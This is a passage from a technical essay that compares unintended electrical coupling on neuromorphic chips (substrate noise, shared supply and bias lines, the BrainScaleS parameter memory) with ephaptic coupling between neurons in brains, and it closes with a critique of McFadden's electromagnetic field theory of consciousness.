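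The noise disappeared within about 20 nanoseconds. Xu and Friedman conclude that, on this substrate, the noise does not affect sampled-data circuits that run below 50 megahertz, because the voltage settles before the next sample. But the membrane of a continuously running neuron integrates any current that flows while the voltage is settling.

Even so, the amount of charge is often tiny. Suppose the substrate rises by 10 millivolts for the full 20 nanoseconds and the transistor normally carries 1 nanoampere. The 12 per cent increase in current delivers about 15 extra electrons to the membrane, compared with 6,200 for the 1-volt step through 1 femtofarad in the previous section. Those 15 electrons would move the 7.72-picofarad capacitor on DYNAP-SE2 by about 0.3 microvolts. At 1 microampere, if the transistor were still in weak inversion, the same substrate pulse would deliver about 15,000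 electrons and move the BrainScaleS prototype's membrane by about 1 millivolt. The same percentage change in current therefore matters much more on a fast chip with large currents than on a slow chip with small ones.

The membrane node also has some capacitance to the substrate. If this were 5 femtofarads, a 10-millivolt shift in the substrate's voltage would displace about 310 electrons, far more than the transistor adds at 1 nanoampere. Most of this displacement reverses when the substrate returns to its starting voltage.

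The rising and falling edges of a digital signal produce substrate pulses of opposite sign. In weak inversion, the effects of these pulses do not cancel exactly. A 10-millivolt rise increases the current by 12.3 per cent, while an equal drop reduces it by 11.0 per cent. If the pulses last equally long, the average current during them is about 0.7 per cent too high. Repeated switching can therefore leave a small net charge on the membrane even when the average substrate voltage does not change.

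These measurements come from general mixed-signal test chips. Mayr, Partzsch and colleagues (2014), in *A Biological-Realtime Neuromorphic System in 28 nm CMOS using Low-Leakage Switched Capacitor*, tested a neuromorphic chip with 64 neurons and 8,192 synapses, but they measured the behaviour of the neurons and synapses, not the noise in the substrate. Xu and Friedman's voltages may not apply to a neuromorphic chip, because they depend on the wafer, the ground contacts and the number of gates that switch together.

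### Shared supply and bias lines

Every supply line has some resistance R and inductance L, including the part that runs through the chip's package. If a block of digital circuits draws a changing current I, the voltage at the chip shifts by

ΔV = R · I + L · dI/dt

A current that rises by 10 milliamperes in 1 nanosecond produces 10 millivolts across 1 ohm and another 20 millivolts across 2 nanohenries. An analogue circuit on the same line receives this voltage shift directly, and can also receive it through the silicon if the line is the digital ground. Aragonès and Rubio found that the package could easily make supply-line noise the largest cause of substrate disturbances at both the digital and analogue ends.

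Disturbances can also spread through bias lines, which carry the steady voltages that set currents, thresholds and time constants, often for many neurons at once. In weak inversion, the current is more sensitive to the gate voltage than to the substrate voltage, because a gate shift of δ multiplies the current by exp(κδ/U_T). A shift of 1 millivolt on a bias line therefore changes the current by about 2.7 per cent when κ is 0.7. The current depends on the voltage difference between gate and source, so designers often connect a capacitor between a bias line and the supply at the transistor's source. A fast supply disturbance then moves both terminals together, and its effect on the current largely cancels.

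On the chip of Mayr and colleagues, groups of 16 neurons share bias voltages, including the firing threshold and the reset voltage. A 1-millivolt error on a threshold line would shift the thresholds of all 16 neurons in the same direction. But the chip processes its 64 neurons one after another in 0.62 milliseconds, or about 10 microseconds each. A disturbance from one neuron could affect the next through the shared line only if it lasted until the next neuron's turn. On a chip whose neurons all run continuously, it could affect the whole group immediately.

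If a shared line has low resistance, distance along it has little effect on coupling. Two neurons at opposite ends of a chip can influence each other through a shared bias line, while a closer neuron with its own bias is unaffected. This coupling depends on how the supplies and biases are wired, whereas direct capacitive crosstalk depends mostly on the distance between conductors.

### The BrainScaleS parameter memory

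Measurements on BrainScaleS-2 show that the settings of many neurons alter the behaviour of another. Each neuron circuit gets 8 adjustable voltages and 16 adjustable currents from an analogue memory, which generates them from stored 10-bit numbers and serves a quarter of the chip's 512 neurons. Hinterding (2024), in *Evaluation of the Calix Calibration and the CapMem Crosstalk*, investigated why these outputs change when many memory cells hold the same number.

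In one test, Hinterding set the number that controls a neuron's membrane time constant to 10, and set the other 127 neurons in the quarter either to 10 as well or to random other numbers. Over 500 trials of each, the first neuron's average time constant differed by 75 microseconds between the two conditions. Hinterding then varied the stored number and how many neurons shared it. The time constant fell by up to about 90 per cent when all the other neurons shared the number, and the effect was largest for low numbers.

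Ordinary settings produce a much smaller error. Apart from the many cells set to zero, no more than 19 cells shared a number in the standard calibration of one quarter. With up to about 20 neurons sharing a number, the time constant never changed by more than 20 per cent. The calibration software avoids large groups of equal values by adding a random offset of up to 5 steps to each starting value.

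Hock (2014), in *Modern Semiconductor Technologies for Neuromorphic Hardware*, describes a mechanism that could explain these results. Hock worked on an early version of the memory, presented in *An analog dynamic memory array for neuromorphic hardware* (Hock, Hartel and colleagues, 2013). Each cell holds its voltage on a small capacitor, which slowly loses charge and needs regular refreshing. To refresh the cells, the chip generates a steadily rising voltage, the ramp, and sends it along one line to all the voltage cells. A digital counter runs in step with the ramp. When the counter reaches the number stored in a cell, switches connect the cell to the line and its capacitor takes on the ramp's voltage at that moment. The cells that supply currents work in much the same way, with a reference voltage derived from the ramp.

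Cells set to the same number therefore connect to the line at the same moment, and each one disturbs it. A node inside each cell discharges from 2.5 volts to the ramp voltage, and the switching transistors push charge onto the line through their capacitances (charge injection). When Hock set all 384 voltage cells on the prototype to 511, the ramp was distorted by several hundred millivolts.

As a precaution, the design connects a cell to the line first and its storage capacitor slightly later, when the line should have settled. With a strong enough amplifier driving the line, Hock saw no significant distortion while the storage capacitors were connected. But a timing mistake on the prototype let the refresh of one number overlap with the next. If all the other cells held the number just above the measured cell's, its output could be wrong by more than 100 millivolts, although one step of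 the stored number should change it by only 1.8 millivolts.

Hinterding's measurements on BrainScaleS-2 also fit a disturbed ramp. With the measured neuron at 10, setting the others to 8 or 9 also changed its time constant, but setting them to 11 had no measurable effect. The ramp reaches 8 and 9 just before 10, so a disturbance from those cells might still be present when the measured neuron connects, whereas cells at 11 connect too late to affect it. A slower ramp reduced the error, presumably because the line had longer to settle. When Hinterding repeated the first test for the neuron's resting voltage at four positions in the quarter, position made no significant difference, which is expected if the cause is a line that reaches every cell. However, the recordings of the ramp come from the prototype, so applying Hock's explanation to BrainScaleS-2 is an inference.

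Hinterding and Hock both call the effect crosstalk. It counts as stray coupling because it is electrical and unintended, but the evidence does not suggest that the neurons' electric fields or membrane voltages act on one another. The cells affect one another through a line that the designers connected to all of them, because their stored numbers are equal or nearly equal. The neurons' spikes don't contribute to this mechanism, so in the experiment proposed earlier, the error would be the same whether the neighbour was silent or firing, and the subtraction would remove it.

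The prototype had another problem with a shared line. Hock wanted to read the voltage cells one at a time through a common wire, using 384 switches to select the cell. A switch that is off has a very high resistance, but so did each cell's output, at about 15 gigaohms. Leakage through the 383 switches that were off was therefore comparable to the current from the selected cell, and the wire settled near the average voltage of the whole array. This leakage is a steady current, so it affects the wire even when nothing is switching.

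Hock proposed correcting the timing, using a stronger amplifier, and adding a transistor to each cell to counteract the injected charge. The added transistors would use less power than a stronger amplifier. They would not have to cancel the charge exactly, since any reduction would make the ramp more accurate.

### Protection and what remains

A guard ring is a band of heavily doped silicon around a circuit, with contacts that give substrate current an easy path to a quiet ground before it reaches the circuit. Xu and Friedman compared a straight guard line with closed rings 1.8 micrometres wide. The line reduced the noise by less than 20 per cent, probably because current could flow around its ends, while a closed ring reduced it by 85 per cent. A disturbance of 15 millivolts would therefore fall to no less than 12 millivolts with the line and about 2.3 millivolts with the ring. The calculated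 change in a weak-inversion current would fall from 19 per cent to about 15 per cent with the line and 2.6 per cent with the ring.

A guard ring works near the surface, so current that travels through a conductive bulk can pass beneath it. The ring also needs a quiet ground, so Xu and Friedman connected the ring they tested to the analogue ground rather than the digital ground, which could have brought noise in. Su, Loinaz and colleagues (1993) tested guard rings, greater separation and a low-inductance substrate connection on a heavily doped wafer. A low-inductance connection helps keep the voltage of the whole bulk steady, which a ring around one circuit cannot do. In *Substrate noise in mixed signal circuits*, England (1998) criticised designers for assuming that guard rings and separation would be enough to control substrate noise, and warned that shrinking circuits made isolation harder.

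A deep n-well gives stronger isolation. Manufacturers place a layer of n-type silicon beneath the analogue transistors and join it to n-type walls, enclosing the transistors' p-type silicon in a separate pocket. Steady current cannot cross the junctions around the pocket in normal operation, but changing signals can, because the junctions have capacitance. If the n-type layer had a capacitance of 100 femtofarads to the substrate and a resistance of 1 kilohm to a quiet supply, about 3 per cent of a substrate disturbance would reach it at 50 megahertz and about 53 per cent at 1 gigahertz. The pocket inside would receive less, because it has a second junction and its own ground contacts. Two neurons in the same pocket could still disturb each other through its silicon, so a well around a whole array mainly protects the neurons from the digital circuits outside.

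Separate supplies remove the resistance and inductance that the analogue and digital circuits would otherwise share. Mayr and colleagues could run their digital circuits at 0.75 volts while the analogue circuits stayed at 1 volt, and TEXEL also has isolated supplies. But unless a well separates the two grounds, the substrate still connects them. If 100 ohms of silicon lie between them and the analogue ground has a resistance of 1 ohm to the circuit board, about 1 per cent of a slow shift on the digital ground reaches the analogue ground, so a shift of 20 millivolts would become 0.2 millivolts. More would get through during a fast edge, because the inductance of the analogue ground line then adds to its resistance. Separate supplies also don't prevent coupling through a bias line that many neurons share.

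Asynchronous logic reduces the disturbance at its source. In clocked logic, many gates switch just after each tick of the clock and draw their current in a sharp burst. Asynchronous circuits, such as those that route spikes on DYNAP-SE2 and TEXEL, have no common clock and switch when a signal arrives. Drawing the same total charge in a pulse of the same shape but ten times longer reduces the voltage across the supply's resistance to a tenth and the voltage across its inductance to a hundredth. The benefit is smaller if many neurons fire together, because their spikes cause many gates to switch at about the same time.

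The remaining noise also differs in timing. A clock produces disturbances at regular intervals even when no neuron fires, whereas clockless routing circuits switch mainly in response to spikes. The disturbance that reaches a membrane through the silicon or the supply therefore depends more closely on what the other neurons are doing. This noise is smaller, so an engineer may find it easier to tolerate, but it is closer than clock noise to an influence of one neuron on another.

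## Ephaptic coupling in brains compared with stray coupling on chips

The fluid between neurons conducts electricity, as does the silicon between a chip's transistors. Because the fluid has resistance, its voltage varies from place to place when current flows through it. Neurons both produce and respond to these variations, but neuroscientists disagree about how much the response matters in a healthy brain.

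### From one neuron's current to another's membrane

Current that enters a neuron at a synapse flows along the inside of the cell, leaves through the membrane elsewhere and returns through the fluid outside. In uniform tissue of resistivity ρ, a current I that enters the fluid at one point changes the voltage at a distance r by

V_e = ρ · I / (4πr)

This is the substrate formula from the previous section with 4π in place of 2π, because the current spreads in all directions and not just downwards from a surface. Brain tissue has a resistivity of around 3 ohm-metres, about 15 times that of the silicon in the earlier example.

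A single neuron has little effect at a distance, because the current it sends into the fluid at one place returns to the cell at another and the two contributions nearly cancel. Suppose that 1 nanoampere flows between two points on a neuron 0.2 millimetres apart. One millimetre away, in line with the two points, the voltage changes by only about 48 nanovolts. If 10,000 parallel neurons at that distance do the same thing at the same moment, the total is about 0.5 millivolts. If their currents rise and fall independently, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total is about 5 microvolts. Synchrony makes the effect a hundred times larger in this example. (As before, figures that rest on assumed or combined values are calculations made here.)

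The neurons must also point in similar directions, or their contributions to the field cancel even when they fire together. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* (Ruffini and colleagues, 2020) describes population field effects as the influence of synchronous neurons on other suitably oriented neurons, whether or not they are nearby.

The membrane voltage V_m is the difference between the voltage inside the cell, V_i, and the voltage outside:

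V_m = V_i − V_e

A neuron responds to differences in the outside voltage along its length. Suppose the outside voltage rises by 0.2 millivolts at one end of a short neuron and stays the same at the other. The inside of the cell conducts well, so its voltage settles in between, about 0.1 millivolts higher. V_m then falls by 0.1 millivolts at the first end, which makes a spike less likely to start there, and rises by 0.1 millivolts at the other. If the outside voltage rises equally all around the cell, the inside voltage rises with it and V_m does not change.

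Some neural circuits use this for inhibition. *Inhibition among olfactory receptor neurons* (2013) describes an example in fish, where nerve fibres end in a region of high resistance around the Mauthner cell, a large neuron that triggers escape. Current flowing out of the fibres raises the outside voltage where the Mauthner cell starts its spikes, so V_m falls there without any chemical signal. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles modulates axonal transmission delays* (2021) describes early work on parallel nerve fibres, in which spikes travelling along neighbouring fibres at slightly different times could synchronise if the surrounding medium was resistive enough.

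### Experiments that change the field or remove other routes

In *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) tested directly whether fields affect neurons by applying weak electric fields to slices of ferret visual cortex kept alive in artificial cerebrospinal fluid. Neurons in these slices alternate between firing and near silence, a rhythm that Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* compares to slow-wave sleep. The applied fields strengthened this rhythm and synchronized it with the field, whether the field was a sine wave or followed a waveform from a living brain. The threshold was 0.5 volts per metre (0.5 millivolts per millimetre), which is within the range of natural fields.

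Fröhlich and McCormick also built a feedback loop, in which electronics monitored the slice's activity and adjusted the applied field in real time. Both positive and negative feedback changed the network's activity. They regard this as direct evidence that neurons and their own field influence each other. But the electronics supplied the extra field, so the experiment does not measure how strongly the slice's natural field affects the neurons on its own.

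*Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (Anastassiou, Perin and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar test on individual cells. Drugs blocked the synapses in slices of rat cortex, and an electrode 50 to 150 micrometres from a neuron passed an oscillating current through the fluid. Other electrodes recorded the voltage inside the cell and just outside it. To study spikes, the researchers also injected a steady current that made the neuron fire two to four times a second.

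The table gives the results for a field that oscillated once a second. The last column shows how strongly the spikes clustered at one phase of the oscillation, from 0 (no preferred phase) to 1 (every spike at the same phase).

| Current through the fluid (nanoamperes) | Field at the cell (millivolts per millimetre) | Outside voltage (millivolts) | Clustering of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.046 |
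| 50 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 0.098 |
| 200 | 5.86 | 0.55 | 0.145 |

The field changed the membrane voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, whereas a resting neuron needs a rise of about 25 millivolts to fire. It shifted the timing of spikes without noticeably changing their number. Anastassiou and colleagues explain that if the membrane takes 100 milliseconds to climb the last 10 millivolts to threshold, an extra 0.5 millivolts brings the spike forward by 5 milliseconds. The timing errors for silicon neurons in the section on crosstalk were calculated the same way, by dividing the disturbance by the rate at which the voltage climbs.

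Slow fields had the strongest effect on timing. At 1 cycle per second, even the weakest field significantly increased how closely spikes followed the field, but at 30 cycles per second only a field of about 5.6 millivolts per millimetre did. When the researchers recorded four neighbouring neurons at once, a slow field shifted all their spikes towards the same phase, although no synapses were working.

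An experiment can also remove the other routes by which activity could spread. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (Chiang and colleagues, 2019) describes slow waves that travel at about 0.1 metres per second through slices of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The waves spread without chemical synapses or gap junctions, the channels that directly connect some cells. Applied electric fields of natural strength could alter or stop the waves.

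The researchers then cut the slice in two. They report in the magazine Physiology News that waves still crossed the cut as long as the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres. They recall that other scientists and reviewers told them this was impossible. In a later study, *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* (2022), weaker oscillations of 5 to 50 cycles per second crossed a complete cut at about the same speed in six slices.

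Chemical diffusion is far too slow to carry the activity across the gap. Potassium ions take around 40 seconds to diffuse 400 micrometres through water, while a wave moving at 0.1 metres per second covers that distance in 4 milliseconds. The field crosses almost instantly, so the neurons must take most of those 4 milliseconds to respond.

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) found in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* that pieces of cortex without synaptic connections could also influence each other's rhythm, but only if their layers lined up. This fits the electrical explanation, because the orientation of the neurons determines whether their fields add up and how strongly a neighbour responds.

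### One-way inhibition in flies

Tiny bristles on a fruit fly's mouthparts each hold a few taste neurons close together, including one that responds to sweet substances and one to bitter ones. *Unilateral ephaptic program underlying sweetness dominance* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that sugar reduced the firing of the bitter neuron. The work later appeared as *An evolutionarily conserved cation channel tunes the sensitivity of gustatory neurons* (2025).

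The researchers ruled out several explanations. Sugar had no such effect in flies that could not detect it, or when the sweet neuron could not fire. The effect persisted when they blocked the sweet neuron's chemical synapses. Activating the sweet neuron with light also inhibited its neighbour, so the sugar itself could not be the cause.

This argument relies on elimination, but a study of smell neurons tested electrical interaction more directly. *Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that used a metal electrode to connect two separate sensory hairs electrically, to test whether neurons in different hairs would then inhibit each other as neurons in the same hair do. The results indicated that a direct electrical interaction is sufficient for this inhibition.

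Larger smell neurons inhibit smaller ones more than the smaller ones inhibit them. The taste neurons break this pattern. The sweet neuron has about half the volume of the bitter one but inhibits it without being inhibited in return. Lee and colleagues traced this to the HCN channel, which opens when a neuron's membrane voltage falls and lets in positive ions that raise it again. When they removed the channel from the sweet neurons or blocked it with a drug, activating the bitter neuron inhibited the sweet one. Flies whose sweet neurons lacked the channel were much less attracted to a mixture of sugar and caffeine, so the direction of the coupling seems to affect behaviour.

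The behavioural result is harder to interpret than the recordings because the channel has another function. *Drosophila HCN mediates gustatory homeostasis by preserving sensillar transepithelial potential* reports that the channel also keeps the sweet neuron from running down the voltage that both neurons depend on. Removing the channel therefore affects this voltage as well as the direction of inhibition.

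### Inference from recordings in monkeys

Slices and fly bristles are very different from a thinking brain. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, looked for ephaptic coupling in other researchers' recordings from two macaques. The monkeys saw a target in one of six positions, remembered it for 750 milliseconds and then looked towards it. Arrays of 32 electrodes recorded the local field potential in each of two connected brain areas that help control eye movements.

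The analysis compares two models of the activity in each area. In the model without ephaptic coupling, the average membrane voltage changes according to

dV_m/dt = −V_m/τ + K ∗ f(V_m) + U

where τ is a time constant, K describes the connections between places in the area, f turns voltage into firing and U is input from elsewhere. The ephaptic model replaces f(V_m) with f(V_m + V_e), so that the voltage outside the cells also affects firing. Pinotsis and Miller asked which model fitted the recordings better. They also used Granger causality, a method that checks whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. They conclude that the electric field guides the neurons in both areas.

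This is much weaker evidence of causation than the experiments on slices. Nobody changed the field in the monkeys; Pinotsis and Miller calculated it from a model of the same neural activity that the field is supposed to guide. The ephaptic model could fit better because V_e captures some synaptic influence that the simpler model leaves out. Granger causality can also indicate an influence where none exists, if a third process affects both signals. The study gives a reason to look for ephaptic coupling during memory tasks, but it can't show that the task would go differently without the coupling.

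### Reasons for doubt

The most common objection is that the voltages are too small. *Ephaptic coupling in white matter fibre bundles* gives 100 microvolts as a typical voltage outside cells in the cortex and notes that many researchers regard the effect on computation as negligible. Shifman and Lewis give the usual explanation in *A generalized platform for modeling electric field effects on neuronal dynamics* (2018): the fluid conducts too well for large voltages to build up. Their earlier paper, *Neural Synchronization Through Electric Field Effects* (2017), describes the coupling as diffuse and nonspecific, unlike a synapse, which connects two particular cells.

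The timing experiments partly answer this objection, because they show that a voltage too small to cause a spike can still change when one occurs. But the neurons in those experiments received steady, predictable input. A neuron in a living brain receives thousands of irregular synaptic inputs, which cause much larger fluctuations than the field does. A shift of 5 milliseconds is easy to detect in a regular series of spikes but may make little difference in an irregular one. Weiss and Faber (2010), in *Field Effects in the CNS Play Functional Roles*, consider field effects well established in epilepsy, where many neurons fire together, but less clearly important in the healthy brain.

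The effect is also hard to isolate. The currents that produce the field also carry signals inside neurons, so no drug can remove the field without changing anything else, but a simulation can. In *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* (2026), removing only the ephaptic term from a model of 100 nerve fibres weakened the synchrony between them, though the pattern of intervals between spikes changed little. Such results depend on how well the model represents the two-way influence between a cell and the fluid around it. Jæger and Tveito (2026), in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, point out that the common models neglect this influence, and instead solve the equations for the fluid, the membrane and the inside of the cell together.

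There is strong evidence that electric fields as strong as those that occur naturally in the brain can alter the timing of neurons' firing, and that ephaptic inhibition operates in some specialised circuits. It is not yet known how much the brain's own fields contribute to thought or behaviour in mammals.

### The comparison with chips

The table compares ephaptic coupling with the kinds of stray coupling described in the previous two sections. The percentages for chips come from the earlier calculated examples, not from measurements on silicon neurons.

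| Feature | Ephaptic coupling | Capacitive crosstalk | Substrate and supply coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Conducting fluid, then the cell membrane | Insulator between conductors | Silicon and metal supply lines |
| What responds | Voltage across the membrane | Charge on a weakly driven node | Transistor currents and charge on the membrane node |
| Range | Up to 0.4 millimetres across a cut; further for large populations | Mostly a few micrometres | Micrometres to the whole chip |
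| Size compared with the climb to threshold | Up to about 2 to 5% | About 0.04 to 1% for one digital edge | About 0.1% or much less for one substrate pulse |
| Direction | Often both ways, sometimes one way | Mostly from digital to analogue circuits | Mostly from digital to analogue circuits |
| Summation | Over milliseconds, if neurons are parallel and synchronous | Over wires that switch together | Over circuits that draw or inject current together |
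| Feedback | Supported by experiments with applied fields | Possible through spikes, but apparently unmeasured | Possible through spikes, but apparently unmeasured |

The effect of either kind of coupling on a neuron depends on how far it moves the neuron's voltage compared with the distance to its threshold. By this measure, brains and chips differ less than they do in field strength. On a chip, a voltage difference of 1 volt across half a micrometre of insulator produces a field of 2 million volts per metre, about 400,000 times the 5 volts per metre near the top of the natural range in the brain. But the chip's field ends on the nearest conductors, while the brain's weak field extends over many cells.

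Duration makes a larger difference. A brain rhythm of one cycle per second pushes a membrane in the same direction for half a second, long enough to affect the membrane's whole rise to threshold. A digital pulse on a chip may reverse its own effect after 100 nanoseconds. Even at the same relative size, the digital pulse will usually affect spike timing less.

#### Is substrate coupling the closer match?

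Ephaptic coupling seems closer to substrate coupling than to capacitive crosstalk. A field carries both ephaptic coupling and capacitive crosstalk, but in the brain that field comes from current in a shared conductor.

The physics largely supports this. Apart from a factor of two, the same formula describes how the voltage falls with distance in the fluid and in the silicon, and in both media the contributions of many sources add up to a single local voltage. A transistor responds to how its gate and source voltages differ from the voltage of the silicon underneath, much as a membrane responds to the voltage difference between its inside and outside.

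On heavily doped wafers, the voltage of the silicon shifts almost equally everywhere. This shift can change the current in every transistor whose gate and source are held steady by wires from elsewhere on the chip, whereas an equal shift all around a neuron has no effect. The chip's ground contacts also limit such shifts, and brain tissue has nothing like them.

Crosstalk still has a counterpart in the brain, since a cell membrane is a thin insulator between two conductors and part of the current that crosses it is capacitive. The chip's closest equivalent to the complete ephaptic route is a disturbance that spreads through the silicon and then moves charge on a membrane node through the capacitance between the silicon and the node. Substrate coupling matches the way the disturbance spreads better than crosstalk does, but its source is usually a digital gate rather than another neuron's membrane.

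#### Direction

A digital wire disturbs a membrane node far more than the node disturbs the wire. The capacitance between them is the same in both directions, but the circuits attached to them differ. The membrane node recovers slowly from a disturbance, while a gate holds the wire near its intended voltage. For example, if a membrane with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad to the wire resets by 1 volt in 10 nanoseconds, and the gate driving the wire has a resistance of 10 kilohms, the wire moves by only about 1 millivolt. This is far below the noise margin of 0.3 volts in the earlier example, so the next gate removes the error.

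Coupling between the fly's sweet and bitter neurons is also one-way, so one-way coupling does not by itself make a chip unlike a brain. It matters more whether the disturbance depends on another neuron's activity, as it does near a wire that carries spikes but not near a clock line.

Spike wires can also make the coupling between neurons mutual. If neuron A's spike wire runs past neuron B's membrane and B's spike wire runs past A's membrane, each neuron can affect the other, although each wire acts in only one direction. A neuron that receives a lot of input but stays below its firing threshold sends no disturbance by this route, whereas a neuron in the brain changes the voltage of the surrounding fluid even when it does not fire. On a chip, only coupling between analogue circuits, either directly or through a shared supply or bias line, could carry influence from a neuron that is not firing.

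#### Position on the chip and in the network

Nearby neurons in the brain often share connections, so cells in the same electric field tend to take part in the same activity. On a chip like DYNAP-SE2, digital circuits can deliver a spike to a distant neuron, and the user or a program decides which physical circuit represents which neuron in the network, so adjacent circuits need not represent neighbouring neurons.

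If neurons are placed on a chip at random, stray coupling between neighbours will mostly link neurons that the network does not connect. Suppose that each of 1,024 neurons receives spikes from 64 others and has eight immediate neighbours on the chip. On average, only 0.5 of a neuron's eight neighbours will be among those 64. Stray coupling could correlate the spikes of unconnected neighbours, but the correlation would have no particular relation to the task.

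Placement need not be random. A program could put strongly connected neurons side by side, and the optional resistor grid on DYNAP-SE2 lets designers use physical position deliberately. Kinds of nearness other than physical distance also matter, as the parameter memory on BrainScaleS-2 shows.

This flexibility allows an experiment that is impossible in a brain. A researcher could run the same network several times, assigning its neurons to different circuits each time, and compare spike timing. Device mismatch would also change with each assignment, so calibration alone would not be enough. The researcher would have to compare arrangements in which the same two circuits represent the same two neurons and only the activity around them differs.

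### A local field potential on a chip

The closest counterpart on a chip to a local field potential would be a voltage that many neurons share, that sums their activity, and that affects them in turn. The disturbance in the substrate or supply voltage when many neurons fire at once appears to fit this description. If each spike makes the digital circuits draw 0.1 milliamperes for 10 nanoseconds, 100 simultaneous spikes draw 10 milliamperes, which is enough to shift the voltage on a supply line with a resistance of 1 ohm by 10 millivolts.

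But the spikes have to be almost perfectly simultaneous. If the same 100 spikes are spread randomly over a millisecond, their current pulses will rarely overlap, and each will shift the line by only 0.1 millivolts. Synaptic currents in the brain last milliseconds, about as long as a neuron takes to integrate its input, so looser synchrony is enough. On a BrainScaleS chip with a membrane time constant of 10 microseconds, a 10-nanosecond pulse lasts only a thousandth of the time constant. Routing circuits that send spikes one after another along a shared line would separate the pulses even further.

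Shifman and Lewis (2018) explain that the low-frequency voltage called the local field potential comes mainly from synaptic activity, while spikes account for the high-frequency part of the recording. Digital spike noise on a chip therefore corresponds more closely to the high-frequency part than to the local field potential.

The analogue supply is a better counterpart because it provides the currents that charge the membranes. Moving the BrainScaleS prototype's membrane by 1 volt in 10 microseconds takes about 0.24 microamperes. If 512 neurons each draw this current at the same time through one line with a resistance of 1 ohm, the line's voltage drops by about 0.12 millivolts. Like a local field potential, this drop lasts as long as the inputs do and includes contributions from neurons that never reach threshold. The drop is much smaller on a slow chip, at about 0.8 microvolts for 1,024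 neurons that have DYNAP-SE2's membrane capacitance and climb by 1 volt in 10 milliseconds.

Both figures assume that all the input current comes from the same line and that nothing else keeps its voltage steady. Designers try to make supply lines less resistive and neuron circuits less sensitive to changes in their voltage, so the effect on a membrane could be far smaller than the voltage drop on the line. The voltage on a supply line also has less spatial detail than a local field potential, which varies with location in the brain and with the orientation of the cells.

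An experimenter could test the comparison by giving many neurons on a chip the same total input twice, once with the inputs arriving together and once with them spread out over time. Every neuron should stay below threshold so that no spikes add digital noise. If the chip has a counterpart of the local field potential, it should be larger when the inputs arrive together. To test whether this shared signal also affects the neurons, the experimenter could hold another neuron just below threshold with a constant input and check whether its membrane voltage follows the signal.

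## McFadden's theory and the field's influence on the circuit

A voltage that many neurons produce together, and that affects them in turn, is close to what McFadden's CEMI theory requires. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, identifies consciousness with information in the brain's electromagnetic field, provided that the field can influence what neurons do. His reasoning has four steps:

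1. Conscious experience is unified, so it must have a unified physical basis.
2. Neurons and logic gates combine information only over time, whereas a field combines it in space.
3. Neurons that fire in synchrony write their information into the brain's field.
4. The field acts back on the neurons and so affects behaviour.

Even if all four steps are true, they do not prove that the field is conscious. McFadden claims that the field explains the facts about consciousness better than the neurons do.

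### Unity and integration in space

When someone watches a red ball roll past, different parts of the brain process its colour, shape and movement, yet the person sees one object. McFadden also points out that people can whistle while riding a bicycle but cannot read while holding a conversation. He suggests that conscious tasks interfere with each other, like ripples from two stones thrown into a pond, because they share a single field.

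A functionalist can reply that a unified experience does not need a unified physical basis. A written description of a round table is not round, and an experience might be unified because all its parts are available together for speech, memory and action. McFadden answers by citing the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that information is physical, from which he infers that integrated information needs a physically integrated carrier. But Landauer's principle implies only that information must have some physical form, not that this form shares the structure of what it represents.

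Patients who have had the main bundle of fibres between their brain's hemispheres cut raise a different problem. They seem to have two separate streams of consciousness, although their skulls presumably still contain one field. McFadden replies that the field weakens quickly with distance, and estimates that one neuron's firing disturbs it over only about 80 micrometres, a region of at most 200 neurons. Chains of synchronised neurons therefore have to relay conscious information across the brain, and the surgery cuts these chains. This reply fits the patients, but it means that neurons do part of the unifying that the field was supposed to explain. Poom (2026), in *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, defends field theories but acknowledges that they also face the opposite problem of explaining why there are separate minds at all, since a field has no natural edges.

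The second step compares two AND gates, which output a 1 only if both inputs are 1. In an ordinary gate, the output appears slightly after the inputs, which may have changed by then. McFadden concludes that the combined information never exists in one physical state. In his field version, two transmitters oscillate to signal a 1 and stay still to signal a 0, and a receiver responds only when both are oscillating. The field around them depends on both transmitters at once, and the receiver can be anywhere within it. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* (McFadden, 2023) gives the simpler example of a compass needle, whose direction combines its own magnetism with the whole planet's.

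Percy and colleagues note that six numbers fully describe an electromagnetic field at a point, three for its electric part and three for its magnetic part, which limits how much information the field can make available there. Many different arrangements of charges produce the same six numbers, so a receiver at that point cannot tell what each source contributed. McFadden objects that a single neuron's firing rate can represent only a tiny fraction of an experience, and the same objection seems to apply to the field at a single point. He compares the field to a broadcast that a thousand people can watch on their phones in different places, but a phone recovers a programme by sampling the field over time and decoding the samples, which is again integration in time.

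McFadden could reply that what matters is the field's whole pattern across the brain. The information is then spread over many places, as it is across neurons, and is unified only if the field counts as one object. He also argues that light experiences neither space nor time between emission and absorption, so the field's information is unified from its own point of view. But in special relativity, light has no frame of reference in which it is at rest, so it does not have the point of view this argument requires.

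### Synchrony and action on neurons

Neurons that fire in synchrony produce a much larger combined field than neurons that fire independently, as the earlier example of 10,000 neurons showed. McFadden cites an experiment from David Leopold's laboratory in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. In two early visual areas, spikes did not correlate with whether a monkey perceived the dot, but slower changes in the local field potential did.

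Epileptic seizures are the obvious counterexample, because they involve very strong synchrony and people often lose consciousness during them. McFadden answers that a seizure's field carries almost no information about the outside world. This answer is consistent with the theory, but it means that neither synchrony nor a strong field is sufficient for consciousness.

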